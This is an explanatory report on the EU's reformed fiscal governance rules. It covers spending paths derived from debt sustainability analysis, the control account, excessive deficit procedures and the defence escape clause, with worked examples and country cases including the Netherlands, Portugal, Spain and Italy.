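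Finally, the deficit must fall below 3% of GDP and stay there for the ten years. If a smaller improvement would meet this condition and keep debt under 60% of GDP in the central projection and all three adverse scenarios, the Commission asks only for that improvement.

### Seven years instead of four

A government can spread the adjustment over as many as seven years if it commits to reforms and investments. Together, these must raise the economy's growth potential, improve the public finances and serve common EU priorities such as energy security. The government must also keep nationally financed public investment at or above its average for the previous four years. This gives some protection to investments such as railways, which a spending ceiling might otherwise delay, but only in countries that ask for an extension.

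If the total improvement is 2.8% of GDP, a four-year adjustment requires 0.7 points a year and a seven-year adjustment 0.4. To stop governments from postponing the effort, the rules generally require the same improvement every year, and a four-year plan within a seven-year adjustment must include at least four-sevenths of the total improvement. If a government fails to deliver its reforms, the Council can shorten the period, which increases the improvement required in each remaining year. Qualifying for the longer period was easier in the first plans, because governments could count ambitious reforms they had already promised in return for EU pandemic recovery money.

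### The safeguards

The debt analysis alone could let one country reduce its debt very slowly while requiring another to reduce it quickly. The regulation therefore sets minimum requirements for every reference trajectory.

Under Article 7, projected debt must fall by an average of at least one percentage point of GDP a year while it exceeds 90% of GDP, and by half a point while it is between 60% and 90%. For heavily indebted countries, this is far milder than the old one-twentieth rule. For a country in an excessive deficit procedure, the average covers only the years after the procedure is due to end. The requirement applies only to the projection in the plan, so a government does not break Article 7 if debt later fails to fall because growth is weaker than expected.

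Article 8 requires a margin below the 3% deficit limit. Governments must keep adjusting until the structural deficit is no more than 1.5% of GDP. While they adjust, the structural primary balance must improve by at least 0.4% of GDP a year, or 0.25% if the adjustment period is extended. On average, an output shortfall of 1% raises the deficit by 0.5% of GDP, so the margin would absorb a shortfall of roughly 3% before the deficit reached the limit.

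Countries with deficits above 3% also face the older benchmark of 0.5 points a year. The Commission illustrates the effect of all three requirements with invented countries:

| Country | Yearly improvement from the debt analysis (% of GDP) | Final requirement, 2025 to 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt above 90%, falling too slowly | 0.70 | 0.80 every year |
| Deficit above 3% for four years | 0.45 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.64 |
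| Structural deficit above 1.5% | 0.30 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 |

The jump to 0.64 comes from the end of a temporary concession that leaves interest costs out of the benchmark through 2027. From 2028 the benchmark includes them, so a country whose interest bill is rising has to save more elsewhere. The minimum requirements can only tighten a trajectory.

### Turning the improvement into a growth rate

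At this point the Commission knows how much the structural primary balance must improve. It converts the figure into a spending limit with one formula:

net expenditure growth = potential growth + inflation − required improvement / primary spending share

Inflation here means the rise in the prices of everything the country produces, and the spending share is primary spending divided by GDP.

The country in the earlier tables has a GDP of €1,000 billion and primary spending of €460 billion, or 46% of GDP. Suppose that its potential growth is 1%, inflation is 2% and the balance must improve by 0.5% of GDP. If spending grew by 3%, the sum of potential growth and inflation, the structural balance would not change. The required improvement equals about 1.1% of spending (0.5 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 1.09), so the ceiling on spending growth is about 1.9% (3 − 1.1). Spending can rise to almost €469 billion, about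 €5 billion less than if it had grown by 3%.

An extension would let this country's spending grow faster by reducing the yearly improvement required. Under the same formula, spending could grow by about 1.5% a year with a yearly improvement of 0.7 points, and by 2.1% with an improvement of 0.4 points.

Under the old expenditure benchmark, officials used a ten-year average of potential growth to keep the limit steady, but they now use each year's estimate. The Commission reasons that the projections already cover 14 or 17 years, and that an average reaching back to the pandemic would distort the first limits. But potential growth is an estimate, and each tenth of a percentage point added to it raises the limit on spending growth by the same amount.

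The required probability, here 70%, also affects the ceiling. Suppose random shocks spread this country's debt around the central projection in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10% of GDP after five years. The central projection must fall by about 5 points over that period for a 70% chance of lower debt, and by more than 8 for an 80% chance. To achieve the extra 3 points, the government must improve its balance by a further 0.6% of GDP or so, which lowers the ceiling by about 0.35 percentage points in each year of a four-year adjustment. Larger shocks would also lower the ceiling, by nearly 0.3 points if the standard deviation were 15% of GDP and the required probability stayed at 70%.

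The limit on spending still depends on an uncertain estimate of risk, but officials now make that estimate before the plan starts and afterwards compare spending with a fixed list of growth rates. In *The European Commission's DSA in the Economic Governance Framework*, a presentation to a working group of the Finnish parliament, D'Elia (2025) stressed that the endorsed path is the only reference during implementation. Under the old rules, a revised output gap could change the verdict on a budget the government had already carried out. A mistake in the debt analysis now makes the ceiling too loose or too tight for several years, but the government knows from the start what it may spend.

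### Who decides? The Dutch case

A government proposes its own spending path in a plan. It may ask for faster spending growth than in the Commission's reference trajectory if it can justify the difference with sound economic arguments. The Commission normally has six weeks to assess the plan, and the Council then sets the path on the Commission's recommendation. If the Council finds that the plan breaks the rules, it asks for a new one. If the government does not send a new plan within a month, or the new plan also breaks the rules, the Council generally imposes the reference trajectory under Article 19.

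The Netherlands went through the Article 19 procedure in the first round. At the end of 2023 its debt was 45% of GDP and its deficit 0.4%, both well within the treaty values. It therefore received technical information, which was consistent with average spending growth of 3.2% a year from 2025 to 2028. In October 2024 the government proposed 4.2%. The plan failed because, by its own projections, debt would pass 60% of GDP in 2033 and reach 70.7% in 2038, while the deficit would rise to 4%. The Dutch Council of State, which monitors compliance with the budget rules, had also concluded that the path did not meet the requirements.

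The government had expected this and had already waived its right to submit a revised version in the plan, according to the European Commission's *Council Recommendation setting the net expenditure path of the Netherlands* (2024). The government wrote that it would regard a path based on the Commission's figures as proper implementation of the rules. The Commission recommended such a path on 26 November 2024, and the Council adopted its recommendation on 21 January 2025.

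After the Dutch elections of October 2025, a new cabinet took office in February 2026 and in April used its right to submit a revised plan. The European Commission assessed the plan favourably on 3 June. The new ceilings are in the Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation endorsing the national medium-term fiscal-structural plan of the Netherlands* (2026), dated 3 July. Ireland also revised its plan after a change of government (European Commission, *Questions and answers on the 2026 European Semester Spring Package*, 2026).

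| Maximum growth of Dutch net expenditure (%) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path recommended in November 2024 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | – | – |
| Path in the text of July 2026 | – | 4.7 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

The government again asked for a higher ceiling than the technical information implied, an average of 3.7% a year instead of 3.3%. This time the Commission agreed because it accepted two changed assumptions. The Dutch plan started from a structural primary balance of −0.4% of GDP instead of the Commission's −0.6%, and newer data on the deficit supported the Dutch figure. The plan also assumed inflation of 2.5% in 2027 instead of 2.1%, because conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices. The higher inflation adds 0.4 percentage points to the 2027 ceiling under the conversion formula. The better starting balance, spread over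 four years, adds about 0.1 points a year.

A spending limit set in cash terms is normally harder to stay within when imported energy becomes more expensive. The Dutch government avoided part of this effect because it was writing a new plan when prices rose. A government in the middle of its term would have found it harder to get one.

The revision also made actual spending in 2025 the starting point for the new growth rates. Dutch net expenditure that year had exceeded its ceiling by an amount equal to 1.5% of GDP, and the excess over 2024 and 2025 together was 1.0% of GDP. The control account, the Commission's running record of such overshoots, also starts afresh with a new plan. The earlier excess is worth about 2% of spending, and the higher growth rates for 2026 to 2028 add about another 2% in total. By 2028 the Netherlands may therefore spend roughly 4% more than under the old path.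 Overspending can still worsen the starting balance, which then requires a larger improvement to reach the same target. Here the target stayed at a structural primary balance of 0.1% of GDP, but the deadline moved from 2028 to 2029.

The revised plan only just passes the deficit test, with a projected deficit in 2039 of exactly 3.0% of GDP, the highest allowed. The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, the government's independent forecaster, expects a deficit of 3.1% from 2034 and debt of 62% of GDP in 2039, compared with 51% in the plan. Under the bureau's projections, the plan would narrowly have failed. According to the Council of State, most of the difference arises because the bureau counts the effects of policies that the government has already announced for the years up to 2034, while the Commission assumes no change in policy after 2029.

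### Criticism of the debt analysis

Wieland (2024), in *Debt sustainability analysis*, a study for the European Parliament, judged the analysis weak on transparency, robustness and credibility. D'Elia, who heads the Commission's unit on the sustainability of public finances, answered the complaint about complexity by arguing that a useful analysis has to include growth, interest and ageing, because the level of debt alone is a poor predictor of trouble. The Commission publishes its methods every year, and outsiders can reproduce most of the calculations in a spreadsheet. This is a good answer on transparency, but it does not settle whether the results are robust, because a calculation can be reproducible even if its assumptions are wrong.

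Wieland also wanted stress tests during the adjustment period. The Commission's method applies adverse scenarios only afterwards, so a country whose adjustment is extended to seven years gets a path that officials have not tested against a recession in any of those years. The central projection also assumes, fairly optimistically, that GDP recovers from the cuts within three years of the end of the adjustment. If the recovery takes longer, debt will be higher than the plan shows.

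The Commission's economists have accepted some technical criticism of how they simulate random shocks. In *The Stochastic Simulations of the Commission's Debt Sustainability Analysis*, Bec, Courtoy and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the existing method ignored the persistence of shocks and assumed that they follow a bell curve. One bad year often leads to another, so a method that draws each year's shocks independently can understate how far debt may drift. Their version allows for persistence and draws on shocks that actually occurred, so it can reproduce extreme years that a bell curve makes almost impossible. They expect the Commission to adopt both changes. A working group of experts from the member states, the Commission and the European Central Bank discusses such improvements, and the Dutch guidance of February 2026 already included refinements the group had agreed on.

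Other critics think the central projection leaves out too much. *The baseline is wrong* (Ziesemer, 2025) argues that the projection should take account of Europe's climate targets. Its simulations suggest that a more balanced climate policy could improve growth and perhaps the public finances. The simulated numbers are uncertain because the scenarios behind them relied on an estimate of climate damage that has since been retracted, but Ziesemer maintains that the qualitative conclusions hold.

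The projection includes the costs of ageing, but only for ten years after each adjustment. *Demographic change will hit public debt sustainability in European Union countries* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Policy Modeling*, applied the EU's analysis repeatedly up to 2052. After the first adjustment, most countries can keep their overall primary balance roughly stable. But as pensions and care take a growing share of the budget, governments have to keep tightening the rest of it, to a degree with few historical precedents. A country that follows its first path should therefore expect later paths to be more demanding.

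Some national fiscal councils are sceptical even about the near future. In a survey by their network, the EU IFIs, councils in nine of the 27 countries considered it implausible that their country's debt would be falling by the end of the adjustment period. They may partly doubt that governments will keep to their paths, but several councils presented detailed calculations in which debt kept rising even if the government stayed within its ceiling.

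## How is compliance measured, and what follows a breach?

Each year, the Commission compares the growth of a country's net expenditure with that year's ceiling and records the difference in the control account. Small overruns have no consequences. A larger one can lead to an excessive deficit procedure if the country also has high debt and a deficit. During a procedure, the Commission judges the government by its spending alone, but which countries enter one and when they leave depend largely on their deficits and debt.

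### How the control account works

Spending growth above the ceiling counts as a debit, and growth below it as a credit. In its Code of Conduct of December 2025, the Council of the European Union illustrates the calculation with an invented country that may raise its net expenditure by 2% a year.

| Billions of national currency | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net expenditure before tax measures | 37.5 | 38.3 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
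| Increase on the year before | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| minus yield of new tax measures | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Growth of net expenditure | 1.4% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| Ceiling | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GDP | 103 | 106 | 109 | 113 | 116 |
| Annual balance (% of GDP) | – | −0.05 | −0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Cumulative balance (% of GDP) | – | −0.28 | −0.39 | −0.13 | 0.02 |

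In 2027 net expenditure grew by 2.7%, about 0.7 percentage points too fast. Multiplying that difference by the previous year's spending of 39.1 billion gives an overrun of about 0.28 billion, which is 0.25% of a GDP of 113 billion. (The table shows rounded figures, so recalculating from them gives slightly different results.)

The government overspent again in 2028, by 0.14% of GDP, but its cumulative balance that year is almost zero because it had underspent earlier. More than half of the credit from that underspending dates from 2024, before the path began. The account includes every deviation since 2023 because that was the latest year with complete data when the Council set the path. Another government might start with a debit from 2024. If that debit later pushed it over the cumulative threshold, the Commission would have to consider the cause.

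The European Commission uses only actual results, not forecasts, so it cannot calculate a year's balance until the following spring. In November 2025 it could not yet assess whether high-debt countries were keeping to their spending paths, because 2025 was the first year covered. The full account for the first four-year plans will not be ready until spring 2029.

In the meantime, the Commission relies on forecasts. Each autumn it gives an opinion on the draft budgets of euro members. In November 2026 its labels were "compliant", "at risk of non-compliance" and "at risk of material non-compliance", according to EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026). A bad label is a warning to change the budget before parliament adopts it. A debit is recorded in the account only after the money has been spent.

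### Which overruns matter?

An overrun can have consequences if it exceeds 0.3% of GDP in one year or 0.6% cumulatively. For the country in the earlier tables, with a GDP of €1,000 billion and primary spending of €460 billion, the annual threshold is €3 billion. If its ceiling on spending growth is 1.9%, its spending can grow by about 2.5% in one year before crossing that threshold.

The government in the Council's example stays within both thresholds. If its total spending in 2027 had been 43.7 billion instead of 43.6 billion, net expenditure would have grown by 3.0% and the annual debit would have been 0.34% of GDP, above the annual threshold. The cumulative balance would still have been a small credit of 0.04%. A government can therefore break the annual limit even if it has spent less since the base year than its path allowed.

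The account compares growth rates, so a permanent pay rise produces a debit only in the year it takes effect, although the government pays for it every year. The cumulative balance therefore shows roughly how far the level of spending is above the path, not how much extra the government has borrowed. A government could overshoot by 0.3% of GDP in each of the first two years and then keep to the path's growth rates. It would never exceed either threshold, but over four years it would borrow about 2% of GDP more than planned (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6).

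Some governments may come to treat this tolerance as money they can spend. The EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026) surveyed national fiscal councils in December 2025 and January 2026. Just over a quarter thought their country would probably meet its 2026 spending target in full, and in many cases they expected compliance to depend on the account's margins.

When a country crosses a threshold, the Commission must write a report under Article 126(3) of the treaty, but only if the country's debt exceeds 60% of GDP and its deficit exceeds 0.5% of GDP.

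### From the report to a procedure

The report examines whether the country has an "excessive deficit", a legal term that also covers excessive debt. A breach of the spending path can prompt a report, and so can a deficit above 3% of GDP, either in the previous year's accounts or in the government's plans for the current year.

Before reaching a conclusion, the Commission weighs what the law calls relevant factors. They include the risks to the country's debt, the size of its deviation from the path, progress with reforms, increases in defence investment, and how growth and inflation have differed from the assumptions behind the path. Governments can add their own factors. Under the Council of the European Union's regulation, serious debt problems are a "key aggravating factor". Economic conditions can count in a government's favour only if they were unexpectedly bad.

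In the altered example, the government could cite its cumulative credit. The Code requires the Commission to consider the cumulative balance whenever a breach of the annual threshold has led to the report, so the country might avoid a procedure.

If the Commission finds an excessive deficit, it makes a proposal to the Council, which normally decides within four months of the spring or autumn date for reporting budget figures. Under Article 29 of the European Parliament and Council's regulation, the Council is expected to follow the Commission or explain publicly why it has not. Ministers can still spare a colleague's country, but the expectation of a public explanation makes this more awkward.

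When the Council opens a procedure, it gives the government at most six months to act, or three in serious cases. It also sets a corrective spending path, which replaces the ordinary one, and a deadline for correcting the problem. In principle the corrective path is the original one with added requirements, which depend on why the procedure began. If the deficit was too large, the path must be consistent with the benchmark of a 0.5% structural improvement a year. If the government broke its spending path, the new path must be at least as strict as the old one and, as a rule, reverse the accumulated overrun by the deadline.

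### Effective action

During a procedure, the Commission keeps a new control account for the corrective path, with a starting balance of zero and the same thresholds. A government that keeps to the path has taken "effective action" regardless of "developments in the headline deficit, structural balance or public debt". The Council does not set yearly deficit targets during the procedure.

If a recession reduces tax receipts, a government in a deficit procedure does not have to cut spending further to prove that it is cooperating. The Commission puts the procedure on hold, so it stays open but does not advance. This is the clearest example of the EU's move from limiting outcomes (deficits) to limiting inputs (spending). In November 2026, the Commission put Belgium's procedure on hold while forecasting a deficit of 5.7% of GDP for 2028, the joint highest in the euro area (The Brussels Times,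 *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring*, 2026).

Under the Code, a government that kept to its spending path does not face a penalty if its deficit is still above 3% at the deadline. The Commission must instead recommend a revised path and, as a rule, one more year to correct the deficit.

This protection is less secure in the regulation. Article 3 allows a revised recommendation only in a severe downturn or exceptional circumstances. Article 10 requires the Council to move to the next stage "immediately" if the data show that a euro member has not corrected its deficit in time. The Code is an opinion by a committee of finance officials and cannot override the regulation, so a strict Council could use these articles against a government that had controlled its spending. Article 9 supports the more lenient reading, because it puts a procedure on hold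 when a government complies with the Council's recommendation, and the only yearly target in that recommendation is the spending path.

A government that exceeds a threshold of the corrective account faces a "strong presumption" that it has not acted effectively. The Commission may still decide otherwise after considering mitigating factors, such as unexpected inflation. It can also escalate a case below the thresholds if there are aggravating factors.

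The Commission is supposed to wait for outturn data before recommending escalation, except in particularly serious cases. In November 2026, before the year ended, it asked the Council to escalate the procedures against Bulgaria and Hungary. It cited a significant risk that the two countries would miss that year's requirements, according to the Budapest Business Journal's *EU Commission Proposes Escalating Hungary’s Excessive Deficit Procedure* (2026).

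### Fines

If the Council agrees that a government has failed to act, the next step depends on whether the country uses the euro. The Council gives a euro member formal notice within two months, with a corrective path and suggestions for keeping to it. If the government does not comply, the Council can fine it up to 0.05% of GDP every six months until it does. The money goes into the EU budget, and the government does not get it back.

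For a country with a GDP of €1,000 billion, the maximum fine is €500 million every six months, or €1 billion a year. The smallest overrun that breaks the annual threshold is €3 billion. The Council removed the minimum fine and let fines accumulate so that they would be "a real incentive for compliance". A government might still accept €1 billion a year in fines for €3 billion of popular spending.

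A separate 2011 regulation for the euro area also provides for an earlier fine, of 0.2% of GDP, once the Council has found that a government did not act effectively. EUalive's *Brussels moves to fine Bulgaria over budget blowout months after euro entry* (2026) described the Commission's November recommendation as a move towards a fine.

The Council cannot fine countries outside the euro, but the EU can suspend some of their funding. It can do this after a finding that a government has not acted effectively, according to Federalna's *Evropska komisija upozorila 11 članica EU-a zbog prekoračenja budžetskih pravila* (2026). The Brussels Times noted that the EU had never imposed a fine or suspended funds under the procedure. Governments have good reason to doubt that it will, which makes the threat weaker than the amounts suggest.

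### Where deficits and debt still decide

Only one of the main decisions depends on spending alone.

| Decision | Condition | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the deficit | Last year's deficit or this year's planned deficit is above 3% of GDP | Outcome |
| Examine the debt | Debt is above 60%, the deficit is above 0.5%, and the control account is over a threshold | Both |
| Find that a government in a procedure has acted effectively | Net expenditure has kept to the corrective path | Input |
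| Close a procedure opened because of the deficit | The deficit is below 3% and the Commission expects it to stay there this year and next | Outcome |
| Close a procedure opened because of debt | The government has kept to the corrective path, and the deficit is below 3% and likely to stay there | Both |

The country in the earlier tables kept its spending exactly at the ceiling in the weak year, while its deficit rose to 4.1% of GDP and its debt to 62%. Its control account shows no debit, but the Commission must still examine its deficit.

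The government could avoid a procedure if the excess over 3% were small, temporary and exceptional. The excess counts as exceptional only if the Council has recognised a severe downturn in the euro area or the EU as a whole, or exceptional circumstances outside the government's control, so an ordinary national slump does not qualify. A deficit of 4.1% is also unlikely to count as a small excess. The European Commission's *Report prepared in accordance with Article 126(3)* (2026) treated planned deficits of 3.3% and 3.4% as close to the limit, but not one of 4.2%.

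The government's good spending record would not help much either. Compliance with the path is a relevant factor, but if debt exceeds 60% of GDP, such factors can influence a decision about the deficit only when it exceeds its limit slightly and temporarily. This country's debt is 62% of GDP, so it could not cite its record in its defence, as it could if its debt were 58%.

A country can stay within its spending path and still have its deficit examined. In June 2026 the European Commission examined the deficits of five countries. Four had kept their deficits below 3% of GDP in 2025 and were included only because of their plans for 2026. According to the Commission's figures, three of the five had also spent less in 2025 than their paths allowed.

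The Council can close a deficit-based procedure before the deadline if the government's deficit has fallen below 3% and the Commission expects it to stay there, "irrespective of any deviations from the corrective path". A government that exceeds its corrective path during a boom could therefore leave the procedure because its tax receipts grew quickly, even though the spending rule was supposed to disregard that kind of luck.

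Once an excessive deficit procedure closes, the ordinary control account applies again, and it includes the years the country spent in the procedure. If the country's debt is above 60% of GDP, overspending in those years could lead to another report, unless a new plan has reset the account.

If a country's debt is below 60% of GDP, the control account is only informative, because the treaty's debt criterion applies only above that level. In June 2026 the European Commission listed 12 such countries outside a procedure. Seven had exceeded their 2025 ceilings by at least 1% of GDP, before any allowance for defence spending, but this did not require a report on any of them. These countries still face the deficit limit, and if they break it, the Commission treats a large overrun on the spending path as a particularly important factor.

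### Comparison with the combined rule from theory

Halac and Yared's combined rule protects a government with low spending, whatever its deficit, and always penalises one with very high spending.

During a procedure, the EU provides much of this protection, since the procedure does not escalate if a government keeps to its path. Outside a procedure it does not, but that may matter less than it seems, because opening a procedure costs a government no money and the corrective path may be the same as the old one. For a government that has kept to its path, a procedure is more like a recalculation of the ceiling than the penalty in the model, although it may embarrass ministers or worry lenders.

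The EU's rules differ more from the theory when a government spends far above its path. They set no limit beyond which every government faces a penalty. A government with debt below 60% of GDP and a deficit below 3% can exceed its path by any amount without penalty.

One argument for this leniency is that a country with little debt is less likely to endanger its neighbours. But debt can then rise for years before the spending limit has any force. By then the government may have made commitments that are hard to reverse, such as higher pensions.

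### Resets, estimates, revisions and discretion

As the Dutch case showed, a change of government can reset the control account. Suppose the cumulative debit is 0.55% of GDP when a government falls. If its successor submits a new plan, it gets a new tolerance of 0.6%, measured from the higher level of spending. No election is needed, because any new government formed under national constitutional procedures qualifies under the Code. Countries with short-lived coalitions can therefore reset their accounts more often.

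The idea behind letting new governments do this is presumably that ministers are more likely to keep promises they made themselves. The regulation gives no explicit reason, but it matches the length of plans to the electoral term, and the Council presents the reform's country-specific approach as a way to increase "national ownership".

When a new government submits a new plan, Article 15 requires the Commission's new trajectory to take account of past adjustment. The trajectory may not postpone the effort or, as a rule, reduce it. The Commission also still assesses the final year of the old plan when the data arrive. These safeguards do not oblige the new government to reverse its predecessor's overrun.

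The estimated yield of tax measures can also decide whether a country crosses a threshold. In the altered example, the debit for 2027 was 0.34% of GDP. If the Commission estimated that new taxes had raised 0.1 billion that year, the debit would fall back to 0.25%, although spending had not changed. Allowing governments to pay for extra spending with higher taxes requires an estimate of what those taxes raise. The Commission makes this estimate so that governments cannot award themselves a credit. Under the Code, it should discuss disagreements with them openly.

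Statisticians sometimes revise outturn data years later. Under the Code, a revision does not change decisions already taken, but it can change the cumulative balance. Suppose the first figures show an annual debit of 0.25% of GDP and a revision raises it to 0.5%. The revised debit exceeds the annual limit, but the Commission does not reopen that year's decision, and 0.5% is still below the cumulative threshold. If a revision pushes a country over that threshold, the Commission considers the nature of the revision in its report.

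The Code does not explain why past decisions stand, but the likely reason is legal certainty, which the old rules lacked. The drawback is that a government benefits if its first figures are too low.

The Commission's overall assessment leaves the most room for judgement. The Code forbids a "mechanical approach" when a government departs from its corrective path. The official reason is that the treaty requires the Commission to consider all relevant factors before it finds an excessive deficit. To prevent double-counting, the Code excludes factors that the Council already considered when it set the path, unless they have since become stronger or weaker.

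Discretion can produce fairer results, for example when a government breaks the annual limit while its cumulative account is in credit. But it also allows the political bargaining that weakened the old rules. In March 2026, however, the European Fiscal Board (2026) criticised the Commission's approach to compliance as "mechanical" and said its formal labels were difficult to interpret without further qualification. Adding qualifications would make the labels more informative, but outsiders would find it harder to check that the Commission treats all countries alike.

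## How does the escape clause for defence spending work?

The Council sets spending paths four or five years in advance, so a government may later face large costs that nobody expected. Under the national escape clause in Article 26 of Regulation 2024/1263, the Council can let an individual country exceed its path for a limited time. Between July 2025 and November 2026, the Council activated the clause for 19 of the 27 member states, mainly so they could spend more on defence.

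A government has to request the clause. The Commission then checks that the country faces exceptional circumstances outside its control, that these have a major impact on its public finances, and that the extra spending would not endanger fiscal sustainability over the medium term. If the Commission recommends activation, the Council may agree within four weeks by qualified majority, a weighted vote in which no single country has a veto. The Council must set a time limit, which it can extend more than once, by up to a year each time, if the circumstances persist. The general escape clause in Article 25 instead requires a severe economic downturn in the euro area or the EU as a whole.

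The Bruegel working paper *Dilemmas for the EU in deficit-financing of defence expenditure* (Pench, 2025) attributes these strict procedures to concern among several governments, notably Germany's, that the Commission had applied the old general clause too permissively during the pandemic.

### The Commission's design

On 19 March 2025 the Commission invited every member state to request the clause at about the same time. The European Commission's *Accommodating increased defence expenditure within the Stability and Growth Pact* (2025) argued that Russia's war against Ukraine and its threat to European security were exceptional circumstances outside any government's control. It proposed a standard allowance for 2025 to 2028:

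permitted excess over the path = rise in defence spending since 2021, up to 1.5% of GDP

The 1.5% limits how far a government's spending may be above its path in any one year. The government cannot add another 1.5% each year. In the earlier example of a country with a GDP of €1,000 billion, the government could spend up to €15 billion a year more than its path allows. Over the four years, it would spend an extra €60 billion if it used the whole allowance from the start, or €37.5 billion if it built up to the maximum in equal steps.

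Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said on 4 March 2025 that the clause could make room for €650 billion of spending across the EU. Pench points out that this is less than 1.5% of the EU's GDP over four years, presumably because officials expected defence spending to rise gradually. For comparison, the Council of the EU's *European defence readiness* puts member states' total defence spending at €343 billion in 2024 and an estimated €381 billion in 2025.

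The allowance covers soldiers' pay and training as well as weapons. The Commission measures this spending using the defence category of the EU's national accounts, which differs slightly from the figures governments report to NATO. For example, NATO counts military pensions and sometimes the coast guard, but not civil defence. A government could therefore raise its NATO figure without getting the same increase in its EU allowance.

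The two measures can also differ in timing. National accounts normally record a fighter jet when the manufacturer delivers it, even if the government paid for it years earlier. Many deliveries will come after 2028, so the Commission extended the allowance to equipment that arrives later under contracts signed by the end of that year. The 1.5% maximum still applies. The extension avoids penalising governments when manufacturers deliver slowly, but also gives them a reason to sign as many contracts as possible in 2028.

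Governments can pay for some of the equipment with loans from Security Action for Europe (SAFE), an EU fund of up to €150 billion. These loans add to national deficits and debts like other borrowing, but the spending they finance automatically qualifies for the allowance.

### How the allowance enters the accounts

The Commission calculates the exact allowance from outturn data, after the money has been spent. It records the permitted excess in the control account as a memo item, which does not count as a debit. Any excess above the allowance is debited as usual.

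The clause also applies to countries in an excessive deficit procedure, where the allowance is added to the corrective path. If higher defence spending pushes a deficit above the limit of 3% of GDP, the European Commission and the Council may choose not to rule on whether the deficit is excessive. This matters most to countries with debt above 60% of GDP, which otherwise can cite mitigating factors only when their deficit exceeds the limit slightly and temporarily. A government cannot count the same defence spending twice, once under the allowance and again as a mitigating factor for another overrun.

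The Commission's communication contains another concession, for countries whose paths are tighter than the debt analysis alone requires. For them, the 1.5% should be measured from the path they would have had without the minimum requirements of Articles 7 and 8, so they could exceed their actual paths by more than 1.5% of GDP. But the Council's texts for Portugal and Spain measure the excess from the growth rates the Council set, and do not mention this adjustment.

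### Portugal and Spain in numbers

Portugal spent 0.8% of GDP on defence in 2021 and expected to spend 1.1% in 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Allowing Portugal to deviate from the maximum growth rates of net expenditure* (2025). Its allowance for 2025 was therefore about 0.3% of GDP. Suppose Portugal's net expenditure that year exceeded its ceiling by 0.5% of GDP. Under the clause, the Commission would record 0.3% as a memo item and only 0.2% as a debit. The full 0.5% would otherwise have counted as a debit and broken the annual threshold of 0.3%.

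Spain's terms are in the Council of the EU's *Council Recommendation allowing Spain to deviate from the maximum growth rates* (2026).

| % of GDP | Portugal | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Base year | 2021 | 2024 |
| Defence spending in the base year | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Defence spending in 2025 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Allowance for 2025 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Defence spending at which the allowance reaches 1.5% | 2.3 | 2.4 |
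| Extra deficit in 2028 if the country uses the full 1.5% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Extra debt in 2028 if the country uses the full 1.5% | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The last two rows come from Commission projections, which assume that each government builds up steadily to the maximum by 2028. The deficit rises by less than 1.5% of GDP, probably because the extra spending also increases output and tax receipts. Portugal itself planned to spend much less. It expected to spend 1.3% of GDP on defence in 2028, which would give it an allowance of 0.5% of GDP.

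The base year can make a large difference to the allowance. A spending path limits growth, so what a government was already spending on defence in 2024 is part of its starting level and does not cause an overrun later. But with 2021 as the base year, the increase up to 2024 adds to the allowance. If a government raised defence spending from 1.5% to 2.5% of GDP between 2021 and 2024 and then held it there, it could exceed its path by 1% of GDP in 2025 without spending any more of its GDP on defence. The formula would not prevent it from spending the extra money on pensions.

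The European Commission chose 2021 as the base year to treat countries that had rearmed early the same as those that waited. There is a good case for this, since the early movers had already had to fit the cost into their budgets. But the choice is hard to reconcile with the Commission's aim that governments use the flexibility only for its intended purpose. Spain's later base year avoids this problem, though it makes little practical difference because Spain spent 0.9% of GDP on defence in both 2021 and 2024.

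### Which countries have used the clause?

The Commission sent the first 15 recommendations to the Council on 4 June 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Recommendations allowing Member States to deviate from the maximum growth rates* (2025), and the Council adopted them on 8 July.

| Council decision | Countries |
|---|---|
| 8 July 2025 | Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia |
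| Autumn 2025 | Germany |
| 17 February 2026 | Austria |
| 12 June 2026 | Spain |
| 9 November 2026 | Italy |

StratPost's *EU Council clears Germany’s defence spending plans* reported that the Council activated the clause for Germany at the same time as it set the country's first spending path. Austria received the clause while it was in an excessive deficit procedure. Bonini (2026) took this as a signal that even countries under strict surveillance were allowed to spend on defence.

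Sources conflict on when Spain was authorised to use the clause. The Council's defence web page says that 18 countries had it "as of February 2026". That number would have to include Spain, because 16 countries had the clause before Austria, according to Agence Europe's *Austria authorised to activate escape clause in Stability Pact* (2026). But Spain did not request the clause until 13 April, and Agence Europe's *Spain authorised to activate Stability and Growth Pact flexibility* dates the Spanish decision to Friday 12 June. The Council last reviewed its page on 17 June, so its staff may have updated the number of countries but not the month.

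Italy waited longer because it was in a deficit procedure. MNI's *Italy To Seek Escape Clause Once Exits EDP* reports that Italian officials feared that if Italy activated the clause after leaving the procedure, it would soon be placed in a new one. Italy applied on 11 September 2026. On 8 October the Commission said that activation would not endanger Italy's fiscal sustainability, according to Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026). Di Capua's *Ok Ue all'Italia sulla clausola di flessibilità per difesa ed energia* (2026) reports that the Council approved the request on 9 November.

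That left eight countries without the clause: Cyprus, France, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden.

### Energy security inside the same ceiling

Italy's request covered energy as well as defence. Conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices in 2026, and finance minister Giancarlo Giorgetti wanted more room in the budget to respond. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that he proposed using the defence clause for energy costs and, if matters got worse, having the EU activate the general escape clause. Failing that, he favoured coordinated use of national clauses.

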